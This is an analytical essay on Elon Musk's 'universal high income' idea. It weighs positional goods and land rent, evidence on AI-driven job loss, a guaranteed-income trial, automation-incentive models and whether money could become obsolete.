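Space and comfort are the easy parts of a penthouse to provide. A large, well-insulated home with a fine kitchen and a robot to clean it takes materials, energy and work. If robots can provide all of these cheaply, everyone could have such a home, and in that sense Musk is right about the penthouse. This would take time. Briefs' *Musk's "Universal High Income" Pitch Hits A 4 Million-Home Wall* (2026) cites estimates by economists at the property site Realtor.com that the United States is short of 4 million to 10 million homes. Construction can end that shortage, but cheques that arrived before the homes would mostly push up rents.

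A good address is harder to provide for everyone because land near Central Park is a fixed-supply good, meaning nobody can produce more of it when demand rises. AI "will not make land in Tokyo or Manhattan more abundant", as The American Spectator's *When Billionaires Abolish Economics* puts it. Builders can put more homes on each acre, so more people can have a good address, but each gets a smaller share of the land.

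Some people want a penthouse for the light and quiet, but others want to live above everyone else or own something their friends can't get. For the second group, a penthouse is a positional good, something valued partly because others have less of it. More output can't give everyone that status, because one person can rank higher only if someone else ranks lower.

The economist Fred Hirsch made the distinction between material and positional goods famous in his 1976 book *Social Limits to Growth*. Shaharit's *If everyone stands on tiptoe, no one sees better* (2016), a discussion of the book, takes its title from Hirsch's best-known image. One person in a crowd can see better by standing on tiptoe, but if everyone does it, they all have the same view as before and are less comfortable.

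Hirsch's "positional economy" covers more than status. The book's definition, which Donald Hirsch quotes in *Some reflections on the positional economy 25 years on*, includes anything "scarce in some absolute or socially imposed sense" and anything that crowding makes worse. A quiet beach would qualify on the second ground, even for someone who only wants to swim. This article keeps fixed supply and status apart, because a new beach helps the swimmer but may do nothing for someone who wants the most exclusive one.

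In a chapter called *The Neglected Realm of Social Scarcity*, Fred Hirsch argued that no amount of growth can satisfy the desire for social distinction, exclusive access or positions of leadership. He also expected these desires to matter more as people got richer. A hungry person spends extra money on food, but someone with plenty of food, clothes and furniture is more likely to spend it on a better neighbourhood or a more prestigious school. Each further rise in output would then do less to give people what they want. If he was right, Musk's critics would have their strongest case in a very rich economy.

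### A hundred people and ten top floors

In an imaginary town, 100 adults each have an income of $100,000. They live in ten towers, each with ten floors and one flat per floor, and all the flats are the same inside. Everyone would like a top-floor flat, but there are only ten.

If each person would give up a fifth of their income to live on the top floor, landlords can charge $20,000 a year more for those ten flats than for the rest. Suppose the output of everything else then rises a hundredfold and each person's income rises to $10 million, while other prices stay the same. If people would still give up a fifth of their income, the extra charge for a top-floor flat rises to $2 million. The townspeople are far richer, but 90 of them still live below the top floor.

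Equal incomes do affect who gets the top floors. When incomes are unequal, the richest people can outbid everyone else, including people who care more about the view, whereas equal incomes would let the ten people willing to give up the most for a top floor have one. The town could also hold a lottery or let everyone take turns, with one year in ten at the top. All of these are reasonable answers to @Not_the_Bee's question, but the town would still have only ten top floors.

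The town could also pull down the towers and build 100 bungalows. Every home would then be on the top floor, with its own roof terrace and no footsteps overhead. The bungalows would need about ten times as much land, and nobody would have a view over their neighbours. With enough land, then, everyone could have some of what people like about a penthouse, but they could not all live above everyone else, however much the town built.

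### Houses, status and land

Several of Musk's critics point to goods that are hard to multiply, though they don't all mean the same ones. Pratyush Rai, chief executive of the software company Merlin AI, wrote that if everyone received a high income, "everyone's competing for the same houses, land, schools, lifestyle". Fox Business quoted him among the sceptics in its report on Musk's first post.

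Rai is right about land but not about houses, at least in the long run. If the number of houses never changed, larger incomes would just raise house prices, but Musk predicts that robots will build far more houses. Rai is partly right about schools. AI tutors might give every child excellent teaching, but the most selective school in the city can't admit every child and remain selective.

Michael Saylor, the billionaire founder of the software firm Strategy, put more weight on status. *Elon Musk says AI will make money disappear* (Fore, 2026) reports an August interview in which Saylor said, "Everybody doesn't get a Hampton's house," and added that not everyone gets a private jet or a yacht either. He agreed with Musk that AI could make necessities very cheap or even free. But he thought people would then spend their money on scarcer things, because "we're status-oriented animals", and that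 if everyone got a house, someone would want one twice as big.

His examples are not equally good. A house in the Hamptons, the seaside resort area east of New York City, needs a piece of a particular coast. Jets and yachts come out of factories and shipyards, and a sufficiently productive economy could build one for everybody, though the airports and harbours would be very crowded. Saylor's stronger point is that luxury is relative. He observed that Henry VII had no X-rays or dental crowns, which are now commonplace in rich countries, and that people who could feed themselves for $3 a day will pay $300 for a meal in a New York restaurant. This is a good reason to expect that people will go on competing. It is not much of an argument against abundance, since most people would rather envy a neighbour's yacht than go without a dentist. (Strategy has also built its business around Bitcoin, an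 asset whose supply is capped, so Saylor has a commercial interest in scarcity.)

In *What Would Henry George Say?*, Ibrahima Dramé (2026) makes a narrower objection that is therefore harder to answer. Dramé accepts that more money need not raise the price of goods whose supply can expand with demand, but the supply of land is fixed. If the government gives everyone more to spend, some of that money will go on land, and land prices may rise. Henry George, an American economist, warned about this in *Progress and Poverty* in 1879, although he also supported paying citizens a dividend out of rising land values.

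Dramé doesn't think this defeats Musk's argument or the case for sending people cash, only that it raises the question of how to stop land prices from absorbing part of the benefit. That seems right. A tenant whose income rises by $50,000 and whose rent rises by $10,000 is still much better off, but the landlord also gains without producing anything extra.

### More homes, more places, less envy

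One good reply from Musk's supporters is that a city can fit more homes on its land by building upward. Cheap robotic construction would make tall buildings affordable in places where they are too expensive now. This would help people who want to live near jobs, friends and theatres. It would help less with views and sunlight, since each new tower blocks some of them for the buildings behind it. Local planning rules could also prevent the towers from being built at all.

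Another reply is that the supply of good places can grow. Faster transport could bring more of the coast within reach of a city, and a rich society could build new towns and parks or restore ugly places. If people no longer had to live near a job, many would move away from expensive cities. In *Fred Hirsch's Social Limits to Growth* (2016), Timothy B. Lee accepts that the supply of some goods is inherently limited, but says that Hirsch drew needlessly gloomy conclusions from this. Although not everyone can have a holiday home in the Hamptons, far more people could have a good house by the sea, and many of them would be satisfied with that.

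People might also come to care less about rank. In the Culture, owning a starship is something of a status symbol for megalomaniacs, but Banks writes that most people consider it wasteful. People can also seek status in different ways. A town that admires its gardeners, chess players and musicians as well as the residents of its best building gives more people a chance to be near the top of something. This can reduce the frustration that Hirsch described, but it can't put everyone first. Musk gives no reason to think that a larger income would make people less competitive.

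### When cheaper goods raise the rent, and when they don't

Both Saylor and Dramé suspect that money saved on cheap goods will flow into scarce ones. In a mathematical paper, *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition*, Song (September 2026) works out that this depends on how much people still spend on the cheap goods.

The model economy has an automated good, which machines make from a general resource; a fixed-supply good, which for simplicity can be land; and the general resource itself, which people can also consume directly. As the machines improve, each unit of the automated good takes less of the resource to make, and its price falls to match.

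In the main version, people divide whatever they have left after buying automated goods between land and direct use of the resource, and they do so in a fixed ratio. The total rent on land is then:

rent = (β/γ) × (M − qX)

Here M is the total amount of the general resource, q is the price of one automated good and X is the number that people buy, so qX is what they spend on automated goods. β and γ are the weights that people put on land and on direct use of the resource. People use directly whatever part of the resource doesn't go into the machines, so direct use equals M − qX. Spending on land is always β/γ times direct use, which gives the rent.

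Suppose the two weights are equal and there are 100 units of the resource. If automated goods take 40 units, 60 are left and the rent is 60. If they take only 10, the rent is 90. The rent and the remaining resource can add up to more than 100 because rent is a transfer from the people who use the land to the people who own it, and doesn't use anything up.

The table shows what happens in this economy when the price of the automated good falls from 1 unit of the resource to 0.1. The effect on the rent depends on how much more of the good people buy.

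| Price of one automated good | Number bought | Resource spent on them | Rent on land |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 40 | 60 |
| 0.1 | 100 | 10 | 90 |
| 0.1 | 400 | 40 | 60 |
| 0.1 | 600 | 60 | 40 |

If people want little more of the automated good and buy only 100, they spend less than before and have more left to bid for land, so the rent rises. If they buy ten times as many as before, they spend all the savings on the extra goods and the rent stays the same. If they buy even more, the rent falls. Automation therefore doesn't have to make land more expensive, although Saylor and Dramé might lead one to expect that it does, and very cheap goods are not enough to keep land affordable.

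Song relates the result to how quickly people tire of extra automated goods. In a simulation where the value of an extra unit falls steeply as people acquire more, the price of the fixed good rises by 7.1 from about 2.8 as the machines improve. Where the value falls slowly, the price drops by 3.7, almost to zero. At a rate between the two, the price doesn't change. Hirsch assumed in effect that people do tire of material goods, which would mean that rents rise in a rich society. That assumption is plausible for food and furniture but less obvious for medicine, since people might go on paying for a longer life more or less indefinitely.

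The formula also limits how far rents can rise. Even if automated goods cost nothing, the rent in the example can't exceed 100, because that is all of the resource people have to bid with. Land would still become vastly more expensive when measured in automated goods.

In the model, taxing some people to send cheques to others raises the price of land only if the recipients would spend more of each extra dollar on land than the taxpayers would have. Poor people who need better food and medical care might spend less of it on land, in which case the cheques would slightly lower the price. Rai's prediction that everyone would bid for the same land therefore depends on an unstated assumption about how people spend extra money.

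Equal cheques would not give people equal access to the best places while a few people owned them. With equal weights, the share of land each person gets to use is the average of their share of purchasing power before rent and their share of land ownership. If 100 people have equal purchasing power and one of them owns all the land, the owner gets to use 50.5 per cent of it, which is the average of 1 per cent and 100 per cent. Each of the others gets 0.5 per cent. If everyone owned the same amount of land, each person would get 1 per cent.

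Song's results are theorems and simulations, not estimates of any real economy, and the model's simplifications affect how well they apply to penthouses. In the model, automated goods sell at cost, but a company with a monopoly on robots could keep prices high and take the savings as profit. The total amount of the general resource is also fixed in the model. If AI brought more energy and materials into use, people would have more to spend on land, and rent could rise even if they spent more on automated goods.

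The model also has only one scarce good, land, and its supply never changes. Real developers would build upward or develop new locations when rents rise, so the model probably exaggerates how much growing demand for homes would raise rents over several decades. Leaving out status has the opposite effect. People in the model want land for its own sake, not because their neighbours have less of it. Song notes that concern for relative position could keep people competing after their other wants were satisfied, and that this would make them worse off in ways the model doesn't include.

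## An income on top of wages or in place of them

However cheap goods become, a cheque's effect on a household depends on whether anyone there still has a job. Fox Business used this point to separate the two ideas, describing UBI as support for people's basic needs while they go on working and writing that many who promote UHI "preach a departure from the need to work entirely". It named none of these promoters, and the definition of UBI doesn't require anyone to have a job. But the distinction is still useful, because most UBI proposals assume an economy in which recipients also earn wages, while Musk has usually predicted one in which wages disappear.

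### One household, with and without wages

Suppose a couple with one child take home $2,500 a month each and spend all of it. The government then sends each adult $1,000 a month, the amount Yang proposed. Prices and taxes stay the same, to keep the example simple.

| Who has a job | Wages | Cheques | Total | Left after $5,000 of bills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both adults | $5,000 | $2,000 | $7,000 | $2,000 |
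| One adult | $2,500 | $2,000 | $4,500 | −$500 |
| Neither | $0 | $2,000 | $2,000 | −$3,000 |

While both adults work, they could use the cheques to save for a house, or one of them could go half-time and the family would still have $750 a month more than before. If one adult loses a job, the cheques cover most of the missing wage and allow time to look for a decent new job. If neither can find work, the same $2,000 pays for little more than the rent.

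To pay their old bills without wages, the couple would need $30,000 a year each. To live as well as they did with both wages and cheques, they would need $42,000 each. (If robots halved the price of everything, half as much would do.)

At $50,000 a year each, the couple would have about $8,300 a month and could both quit their jobs even if their employers wanted them to stay. So a high income could replace wages by supporting people whose jobs have gone, which is what Musk has in mind, or by leading people to leave jobs that still exist, which several of his critics fear.

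### Musk's case for the end of wages

Musk has made his argument in pieces over several years. In May 2024 he told VivaTech, a technology conference in Paris, that in a benign future "probably none of us will have a job", and he put the chance of that future at about 80 per cent (Fortune, 2024). People could still work if they liked, but a job would be "kinda like a hobby" (Kelly, 2024, *Elon Musk says AI will take all our jobs*). He said this future would require a universal high income, but he didn't describe one.

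Musk later predicted, in remarks quoted by Knight, that work would be optional in less than 20 years, and perhaps in as little as 10 or 15. In November 2025 he compared working to growing vegetables in the back garden, which some people enjoy even though buying them is easier. Two months later he said that AI could already do "probably half or more" of all jobs that don't involve "shaping atoms", meaning physical work. *Elon Musk says saving for retirement is irrelevant* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports both of these last two remarks.

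The argument is that machines will do nearly every job better than people, so employers will stop needing people, work will become optional, and income will have to come from somewhere other than wages. But work would be optional only if people received the universal income. Without it, those whom no employer wants would be unemployed.

Musk doesn't always predict the end of jobs. In *Elon Musk*, a Gulf News article about his White House remarks in September 2026, Hilotin summarises him as arguing that AI would increase demand for human labour. If that happened, wages would probably rise and a universal income would come on top of them. In an essay that Knight quotes, Dario Amodei writes that long-term income support will probably be necessary for "a significant fraction of the labor force" if AI permanently lowers the demand for labour.

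### Would better machines leave people without jobs?

*Elon Musk's Mistaken Call for a 'Universal High Income'*, an article in the libertarian magazine *Reason*, disputes the claim that better machines lead to fewer jobs. It argues that machines have taken over human tasks for about 300 years while the total number of jobs has kept growing. It accepts that AI might one day outdo people at everything, but predicts that people will keep a comparative advantage in some kinds of work.

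Comparative advantage means it can be profitable to hire someone who is worse at a job if the better worker has something more valuable to do. Suppose a machine does as much bookkeeping in one hour as a person does in ten. If machines are scarce and each can earn $500 an hour designing drugs, renting one for bookkeeping costs at least that much, so a human bookkeeper can charge up to $50 an hour. If machines become plentiful and the rent falls to $20 an hour, the bookkeeper can charge at most $2.

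Comparative advantage is a reason to expect that people will still find useful work, but it doesn't guarantee that the work will support them. A bookkeeper may still have a comparative advantage at $2 an hour but can't live on that wage. This risk is greatest in the world Musk predicts, where machines are abundant and cheap.

Reason's better argument is that people prize human interaction. If a customer wants a human teacher or musician, a machine that teaches or plays better is no substitute. That would hold however capable AI became, though it doesn't show how many people could make a living from such customers.

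Some of Reason's other evidence is out of date. It relies on a journalist's 2023 account of translators, who were specialising in legal and medical texts, using AI to work faster or leaving the trade, while prices fell and customers bought more translation. This fairly describes what happened when AI did part of a job and people had to check the result. But AI systems now take on whole projects in software and other office work, so the translators' experience is weak evidence about what happens when AI does nearly all of a job. Reason also called predictions of mass unemployment speculative because "we don't have artificial general intelligence yet". The predictions are still uncertain, but AI has advanced too fast for its present limits to offer much reassurance about the next 10 or 20 years, the period Musk was talking about.

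Sanjeev Sanyal, the Indian economist who warned that UHI would bankrupt governments, agrees that AI will "certainly cause dislocation" but expects it to create new jobs "in the medium term". Even if he is right, people who lose their jobs will need something to live on until new ones appear. His forecast is a good argument against permanently replacing wages, but a much weaker one against temporary help.

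Widerquist thinks Musk has picked the wrong problem. He writes that automation has accompanied low wages, inequality and job insecurity for decades, while unemployment is no higher than it was in the 1960s. Someone whose skills go out of date usually finds another job, but often a worse one at the bottom of the labour market. Widerquist therefore wants a UBI now, on top of wages, and his case for it doesn't depend on robots taking all the jobs. His history doesn't rule out Musk's forecast, since past machines never did most human work. But it means a universal income could be worth having even if the forecast is wrong.

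### The American job market in late 2026

The newest figures look more like Widerquist's problem than Musk's. *What the latest jobs report means for workers in 2027* (Carbonaro, 2026) reports that unemployment was 4.0 per cent in November 2026, down from 4.5 per cent a year earlier. Hourly pay had risen by 3 per cent over the year while prices rose by 3.7 per cent, according to *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (Rainey, 2026). So most people who wanted a job had one, but average hourly pay bought less than it had a year before.

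The low unemployment rate makes the job market look somewhat stronger than it is. Employers cut 6,000 jobs in November, when analysts had expected them to add about 90,000. Rainey notes that unemployment fell because people left the labour force, which shrank by a million over the year, and the official rate doesn't count people who have stopped looking for work. AI isn't necessarily the reason they left. Bill Adams, an economist at Fifth Third Commercial Bank whom Carbonaro quotes, points to an ageing population and immigration.

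Announcements of job cuts show more sign of AI. *Challenger Report* (Blumenfeld, 2026), a monthly count by the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas, found that American employers announced 75,321 cuts in November, 71 per cent more than in October. Employers attributed 28 per cent of them to AI, and consumer-goods makers and insurers had joined technology firms in giving that reason, according to *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (Inland News Today, 2026). *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (CFi.CN, 2026), a Chinese financial site's summary of the same data, puts the year's cuts attributed to AI at 142,393, 160 per cent more than in the same months of 2025.

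Even if all 142,393 people were out of work in November, they would make up only about 2 per cent of the country's 6.9 million unemployed. Total announced cuts for the year were also 41 per cent lower than in 2025. An employer's stated reason doesn't prove the cause, since a company may prefer to cite AI rather than poor sales.

In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) found no economy-wide loss of jobs to AI in data from the payroll company ADP. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by about 11 per cent between November 2022 and June 2026, while it grew by about 10 per cent in the less exposed ones. Employment in the exposed group is now 19 per cent below where it would have been if it had kept pace, compared with 15 per cent a year earlier. Experienced workers show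 no similar pattern, and the losses are concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks instead of assisting with them.

Economists disagree about how much of this gap is due to AI. *Will AI Replace Juniors?* (2026) cites similar declines in Sweden, but also research in which the effect is much weaker after controlling for remote work, and research that finds no distinct fall in junior hiring. According to *The Capability Transfer* (2026), the European Central Bank and the OECD attribute most of the weakness in youth employment to a cooling economy and a mismatch of skills. Brynjolfsson and colleagues still find the gap after controlling for remote work and interest rates. However, the gap shrinks when they account for education, part of it was visible before generative AI was widely used, and it is larger in their sample than in national surveys. They call their results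 descriptive and don't claim to show that AI is the cause.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues find that firms have mainly hired fewer young people, not dismissed more of them. If AI is the cause, cheques aimed at displaced workers might miss a graduate who never gets a first job, because that graduate has no lost job to show an official. A payment to everyone would reach them.

### A trial of $1,000 a month

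Reason argues that a universal income would itself create joblessness, because people who receive unconditional cash work less and may stop altogether if the sum is large enough. The best American evidence on whether such cash reduces work comes from a trial run with OpenResearch, a non-profit research organisation, and reported in *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024, revised January 2026). The trial randomly assigned 1,000 people to receive $1,000 a month for three years and a control group of 2,000 to receive $50 a month.

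The participants were aged 21 to 40, lived in Texas or Illinois, and had household incomes of no more than three times the poverty line. Their household income averaged about $29,900 before the trial, so the larger payment raised it by about 40 per cent. At the start, 58 per cent had a job. The payments ran from November 2020 to October 2023, and the researchers followed participants through interviews, monthly surveys, a phone app and, for many of them, employers' reports to the state. About 96 per cent answered the last main survey, a high rate for a study of this length.

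Recipients worked one to two hours a week less than the control group, and their partners cut their hours by about as much. Not counting the payments, recipients' own income was about $1,800 a year (roughly 5 per cent) lower. The share with a job was 4.1 percentage points lower, an estimate that combines surveys (2.3 points) with state records (6.6 points). For each extra dollar a household received, its other income fell by about 28 cents, so on average it was still much better off.

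Vivalt and colleagues found no improvement in pay or working conditions, even though people could have used the money to wait for a better job. Recipients' spells without work lasted 0.8 months longer than those in the control group, which averaged 7.8 months. Recipients became more interested in starting a business, but the number who started one did not clearly increase.

This supports a mild form of Reason's claim. Reason's phrase "robust finding" is slightly too strong, since studies of some smaller programmes found no effect on employment. Vivalt and colleagues mention one programme in Chelsea, Massachusetts, which paid $400 a month, and another that gave new mothers $333 a month.

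The trial provides much less evidence about the second half of the claim, that generous payments would lead people to stop working. A payment of $50,000 a year would be about four times the trial's. Multiplying the effect by four would be unjustified, because there is no good reason to think people react to the fourth thousand dollars a month just as they do to the first.

Recipients also knew that the money would end after three years, which made it risky to give up a career. The effect on work grew during the trial, then seemed to fade as the last payment approached and recipients searched more for jobs. A permanent payment could therefore have a larger effect. Because only 1,000 people in two large regions received the money, employers had no reason to change wages or staffing, as they might if everybody received it.

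The trial also took place when jobs were plentiful and pay for low-income workers was rising quickly, so it measured how many people chose to work less when work was available. If machines did nearly everything, as Musk expects, that choice would hardly exist, and a fall in working hours would do little harm to the economy. The trial can help a government that is considering a modest supplement to wages today, but it doesn't show how people would live on a high income without wages.

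### Why a UBI wouldn't stop firms from automating

If firms keep automating, a payment that starts as a supplement to wages might end up replacing them. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, March 2026) presents a mathematical model of firms' decisions to automate, in which a UBI raises living standards but doesn't change those decisions.

In the model, several identical firms compete, and each decides what share of its tasks to give to AI. Workers spend part of their wages on the firms' products, so each lost job reduces sales for all the firms. A firm that automates keeps all the savings in labour costs but loses only a fraction of the sales, because its rivals lose the rest.

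In one of the paper's examples, converted to dollars, a worker costs $100 per task and AI costs $30, so automation saves $70. The displaced worker recovers $30 of the lost $100 through a new job or benefits. Workers spend half of their income on the firms' products, so the remaining $70 loss reduces sales by $35. With seven firms, the one that automated loses only $5 of those sales and gains $65 overall.

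In this example, the cost of fitting AI into a task rises steadily from nothing for the easiest task to $100 for the hardest. Each firm automates until this cost equals its gain of $65, at which point AI does 65 per cent of its tasks. If the seven firms could decide together, they would count the whole $35 of lost sales and stop at 35 per cent. All of them would earn higher profits, and fewer people would lose their jobs. But each firm does better by automating more, whatever the others do, so a voluntary agreement wouldn't hold.

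The general rule for the share of tasks that each firm automates is:

share automated = (s − ℓ/N) / k

Here s is the saving per task, ℓ is the total loss of sales per automated task, N is the number of firms and k is the cost of fitting AI into the hardest task. A UBI doesn't appear in the formula because, although it gives everyone more to spend, it raises each firm's sales by the same amount whether or not the firm automates another task. In the example, firms would automate 65 per cent of their tasks with or without a UBI. A tax of $30 on each automated task would reduce the gain from $65 to $35 and the share to 35 per cent.

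Cheques that went only to displaced workers, by contrast, would replace some of their lost wages and so reduce the loss of sales. If the cheques replaced all the lost wages, ℓ would be zero and the firms would automate 70 per cent of their tasks, which would then also be the best joint decision. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas warn that their finding applies to an unconditional payment out of general government revenue, not to every kind of UBI. Musk hasn't said who would qualify, so it is impossible to say which result applies to his plan.

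The model assumes that wages are fixed, that each automated task eliminates one job, that the firms' owners spend none of their income on the firms' products, and that displaced workers don't recover all of their lost pay. If new jobs paid more than the old ones, firms would automate too little instead of too much. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas relax some of the other assumptions and find that falling wages or more spending by owners would narrow the gap between how much firms automate and how much would be best for them jointly, but would not normally close it. More productive AI would widen the gap, because each firm would try to take customers from the others.

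The model doesn't include people's decisions about whether to work. If people already received a high income, many would probably demand better pay before accepting a job, which would give firms another reason to automate.

None of this would trouble Musk much, since he wants machines to take over the work. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas also measure gains and losses in money, which they acknowledge understates the benefit to consumers when AI makes goods cheaper. Their result should mainly worry people who hope that a UBI will both top up wages and protect jobs.

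### Purpose and distinction

Musk worries about what people would do without jobs. According to Fortune, he said at VivaTech that the problem would be meaning, not a shortage of goods, and asked whether people's lives would still have meaning once machines could outdo them at everything. In January 2026, he warned that getting everything you want "means that your job won't matter", and that social unrest could accompany a universal high income. His example of a vegetable garden is only a partial answer, because a hobby can be absorbing but many people also like to know that someone depends on their work.

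*Elon Musk’s Egalitarian Nightmare*, in the conservative magazine Chronicles, had already objected to Musk's remarks of November 2025. It dismisses the usual praise of the work ethic and argues that people need work to distinguish themselves. In a secular society, it says, people measure distinction by material success, so if everyone had abundance there would be "nothing left to strive for". Its main evidence is the children of the rich and famous. They are free to follow their passions, but few excel, and many end up bored or worse.

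That evidence is anecdotal, and a universal income would set a minimum rather than make everyone equal. People with valuable shares, land or talents would still have more. But this strengthens one part of the objection. If wages disappeared, people without such assets would lose the ordinary way of getting ahead, while the owners of the machines would stay ahead of them.

Whether the loss of purpose is a reason to reject the cheques depends on why people have stopped working. If machines have taken the jobs, refusing to pay people would leave them without purpose or money. If jobs still exist and people leave them because of a large payment, the payment partly causes the loss. The OpenResearch trial gives only a hint of how people might respond, because recipients gained only an hour or two of free time a week, and most people in both the recipient and control groups still had lives organised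 around work. Recipients spent much of the extra time on leisure, and they reported higher well-being in the first year but not in the second or third.

Semafor, a news site, attributes proposals like Musk's to a lack of imagination. It argues that people have never used new tools just to keep life as it was, and that they will find something to do and "invent new things to value". Its example is the NFT, a tradeable certificate of ownership for a digital item such as a picture. Many buyers lost most of their money when the craze ended, which makes the example awkward, but it does show how readily people can create a new pursuit and compete at it. Some of the new pursuits will become jobs if other people will pay for what they produce, and a universal income will then again come on top of wages. Otherwise, the pursuits may still give people a purpose, but people will have to live on the universal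 income.

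## A permanent payment or a bridge to a world without money

In his April post, Musk presents the cheques as a remedy for unemployment but doesn't say whether they would last a few years or permanently. His words can be read in at least three ways, and the difference matters most to people who would have no wages.

### Relief, replacement or bridge

Taken alone, the post is most easily read as a proposal for relief during a wave of unemployment, with cheques that could stop once people had found new work. Jason Stockwood, the British investment minister, has talked about a UBI similarly. *Elon Musk says money ‘will stop being relevant’ in the future* (Rogelberg, 2026) quotes him as wanting "some sort of UBI" to help "soft-land those industries that go away", along with retraining.

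Musk's forecasts that work will become optional suggest that the payment would permanently replace wages. If jobs never return as the main source of income, people will keep needing it.

But in November 2025 Musk told the Indian stockbroker and podcaster Nikhil Kamath that money would disappear (transcript in The Singju Post, 2025). In that case, the cheques would be a bridge, needed only until goods were so plentiful that nobody had to pay for them.

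Several commentators took the April proposal to be permanent, or at least open-ended. The financial news site TheStreet, in an article the Miami Herald ran as *Elon Musk has a shocking message on AI and robots*, wrote that a "permanent, federally funded universal income program" would require sustained deficit spending. It also reported the Indian economist Sanjeev Sanyal's warning that large permanent programmes are hard to sell when governments are already deep in debt. eWeek and PJ Media (2026) called the cheques only "recurring", and recurring payments can still end, as unemployment benefit does. International Business Times' *Elon Musk Advocates Universal High Income Government Checks* (2026) described them as "a practical bridge to a new economic reality". None of these descriptions is Musk's own. TheStreet also reported that he saw the current job losses as a downside of transition,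 which is hard to reconcile with a permanent payment.

Relief could also turn into a replacement for wages without anyone planning it. If a town of 100 adults paid $30,000 a year to anyone without a job, it would spend $120,000 a year with 4 people out of work. With 80 out of work, it would spend $2.4 million, close to the $3 million it would cost to pay everyone. By then most of the town would be living on a scheme meant for a temporary emergency, and ending it would be almost as drastic as ending a universal income.

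### How money is supposed to lose its use

Musk's prediction depends on his view of what money is. He told Kamath that it is "an information system for labor allocation", meaning that people use it to get other people to do things. Someone stranded on a desert island with a trillion dollars has nobody to hire, so the money is worthless. If robots can do all the work and satisfy every human need, he argued, there will be no human labour left to allocate, and money "disappears as a concept". He expected this in the long term and gave no date, but he did give a milestone, the point at which AI and robots can mine their own materials and make their own chips and solar panels.

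Musk repeated the claim in June 2026, telling Peter Diamandis, who chairs the XPrize Foundation, which runs technology competitions, that money would "stop being relevant at some point in the future". SpaceX's stock market listing was about to make Musk the world's first trillionaire. When Diamandis asked whether money was losing its value just as Musk was becoming a multi-trillionaire, Musk replied, "Yeah, pretty much."

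A month later, in The Economist's *The full-length interview with Elon Musk* (2026), Musk told the magazine's editor-in-chief, Zanny Minton Beddoes, "Money won't matter in 2036." He asked what anyone would want it for once robots and AI provided more than any human could consume. When Minton Beddoes asked how people who lost their jobs would live, Musk said there would be universal high income and, when pressed, that "the treasury should just simply issue people checks". She raised the risk of inflation, but he predicted deflation. He also thought taxation would become "somewhat irrelevant".

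Money is useless on the desert island because there is nobody to trade with. But the residents of a city full of robots would still have to settle who gets the best-placed homes, as Royle (2025) points out in *Bad luck, six-figure earners*. Musk gave Kamath a partial answer when he said that energy would probably become the "de facto currency". People would then need energy to spend, so a universal income might continue as a monthly allowance of electricity, which would still be a kind of money.

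The Mises Institute's *Will Money Matter in an Economy That Is Significantly More Productive?* raises a broader objection, that more complex production creates more opportunities for trade and so makes money more necessary. The institute promotes the Austrian school of economics, which favours free markets. A factory choosing between steel and aluminium, for example, can't easily compare their costs unless both have a price. This is a good reason to expect businesses to keep using prices, but a weaker reason to think households would need money. A family might get free food from a robotic farm that still kept its accounts in dollars.

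Vinod Khosla, a venture capitalist and early investor in OpenAI, accepted Musk's prediction with one condition. Money won't matter in 2036, he wrote, "only if the politics permits this great abundance". *Elon Musk’s vision of a post-money future got mocked* (Lichtenberg, 2026) connects the remark to an essay in which Khosla warned that a small elite might thrive while everyone else faced economic instability. The condition is important because a robot's owner doesn't have to give away the house it builds, even if building it costs almost nothing.

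### Why send cheques if money won't matter?

The Mises Institute's writer noticed an apparent contradiction in the Economist interview, asking "why would sending out checks matter if money does not matter?" The writer resolves this by saying that Musk wants the cheques during the transition to an abundant economy, not at the end of it.

One of Musk's remarks in the interview supports the idea that the cheques are a bridge. After predicting that money wouldn't matter in 2036, he added, "I guess between now and then you'll need money, sure." He and Beddoes were discussing how his companies would earn a profit, not the cheques. But the remark is enough to remove the contradiction, because someone can want the Treasury to send cheques in 2030 and expect them to be pointless in 2036.

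*Elon Musk gives future-gazing vision for humanity*, The Economist's article about the interview, explains that Musk considers the cheques safe because machines will produce an endless supply of goods. That supply would not yet exist during the transition, so his reason for thinking the cheques safe would be weakest in the years when people needed them most.

The bridge would also be short. Cheques that began in January 2027 would run for nine years before 2036. Musk told Kamath that work might become optional in as little as 10 or 15 years, which means late 2035 at the earliest. If he is right about both dates, for at most a few months nobody would need to work but everybody would still need money. For most of the bridge, many people would still have jobs, and the cheques would add to their wages. His dates are too loose to treat as a timetable, but they imply that UHI would replace wages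 only briefly, if at all.

Musk might avoid this difficulty if "income" meant a standard of living rather than a sum of money. The cheques could then end while the high income continued as free housing, food and medical care. Many of his earlier remarks can be read this way, but not the April post, which refers to cheques.

The payment could still be permanent, because prices wouldn't all vanish together. Suppose someone spends $1,200 a month on things that robots could make and $800 on the land under their home. If the first group became free and the cost of the land stayed the same, the payment could shrink but couldn't stop, because this person would still need $800 a month.

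Congress could also create the payment without an end date, and even someone who believes Musk's forecast has good reason to prefer that. If the payment expired in 2036 and Musk turned out to be wrong, people without wages would lose their income while they still had rent to pay. Continuing the payment after people no longer needed money would do little harm.

### Santens's charge of delay

UBI's advocates generally want a permanent payment that starts soon. BIEN's definition requires regular payments but sets no minimum duration, so a temporary scheme could in principle qualify. Van Parijs, though, saw the payment as a foundation for a life, which it could hardly be if people knew it would end.

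Santens argued in 2024 that Musk's word "high" postpones the payment. No government can afford a universal high income yet, so promising one puts off both the cheques and the taxes on people like Musk until after mass unemployment arrives. Santens sums up this attitude as "We can worry about that stuff later." He thinks a UBI is already overdue and calls it "an inherited technological dividend".

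Santens also asks what would happen if mass unemployment never came and people who lost good jobs kept finding worse ones, as in Widerquist's account. There would then be no obvious moment to start. The American job market of late 2026 is close to what Santens describes.

Musk has called for cheques more directly since Santens wrote, which counts somewhat against the idea that he only wants to delay them. However, he still hasn't given a start date, and that allows a government to wait, whatever his motive.

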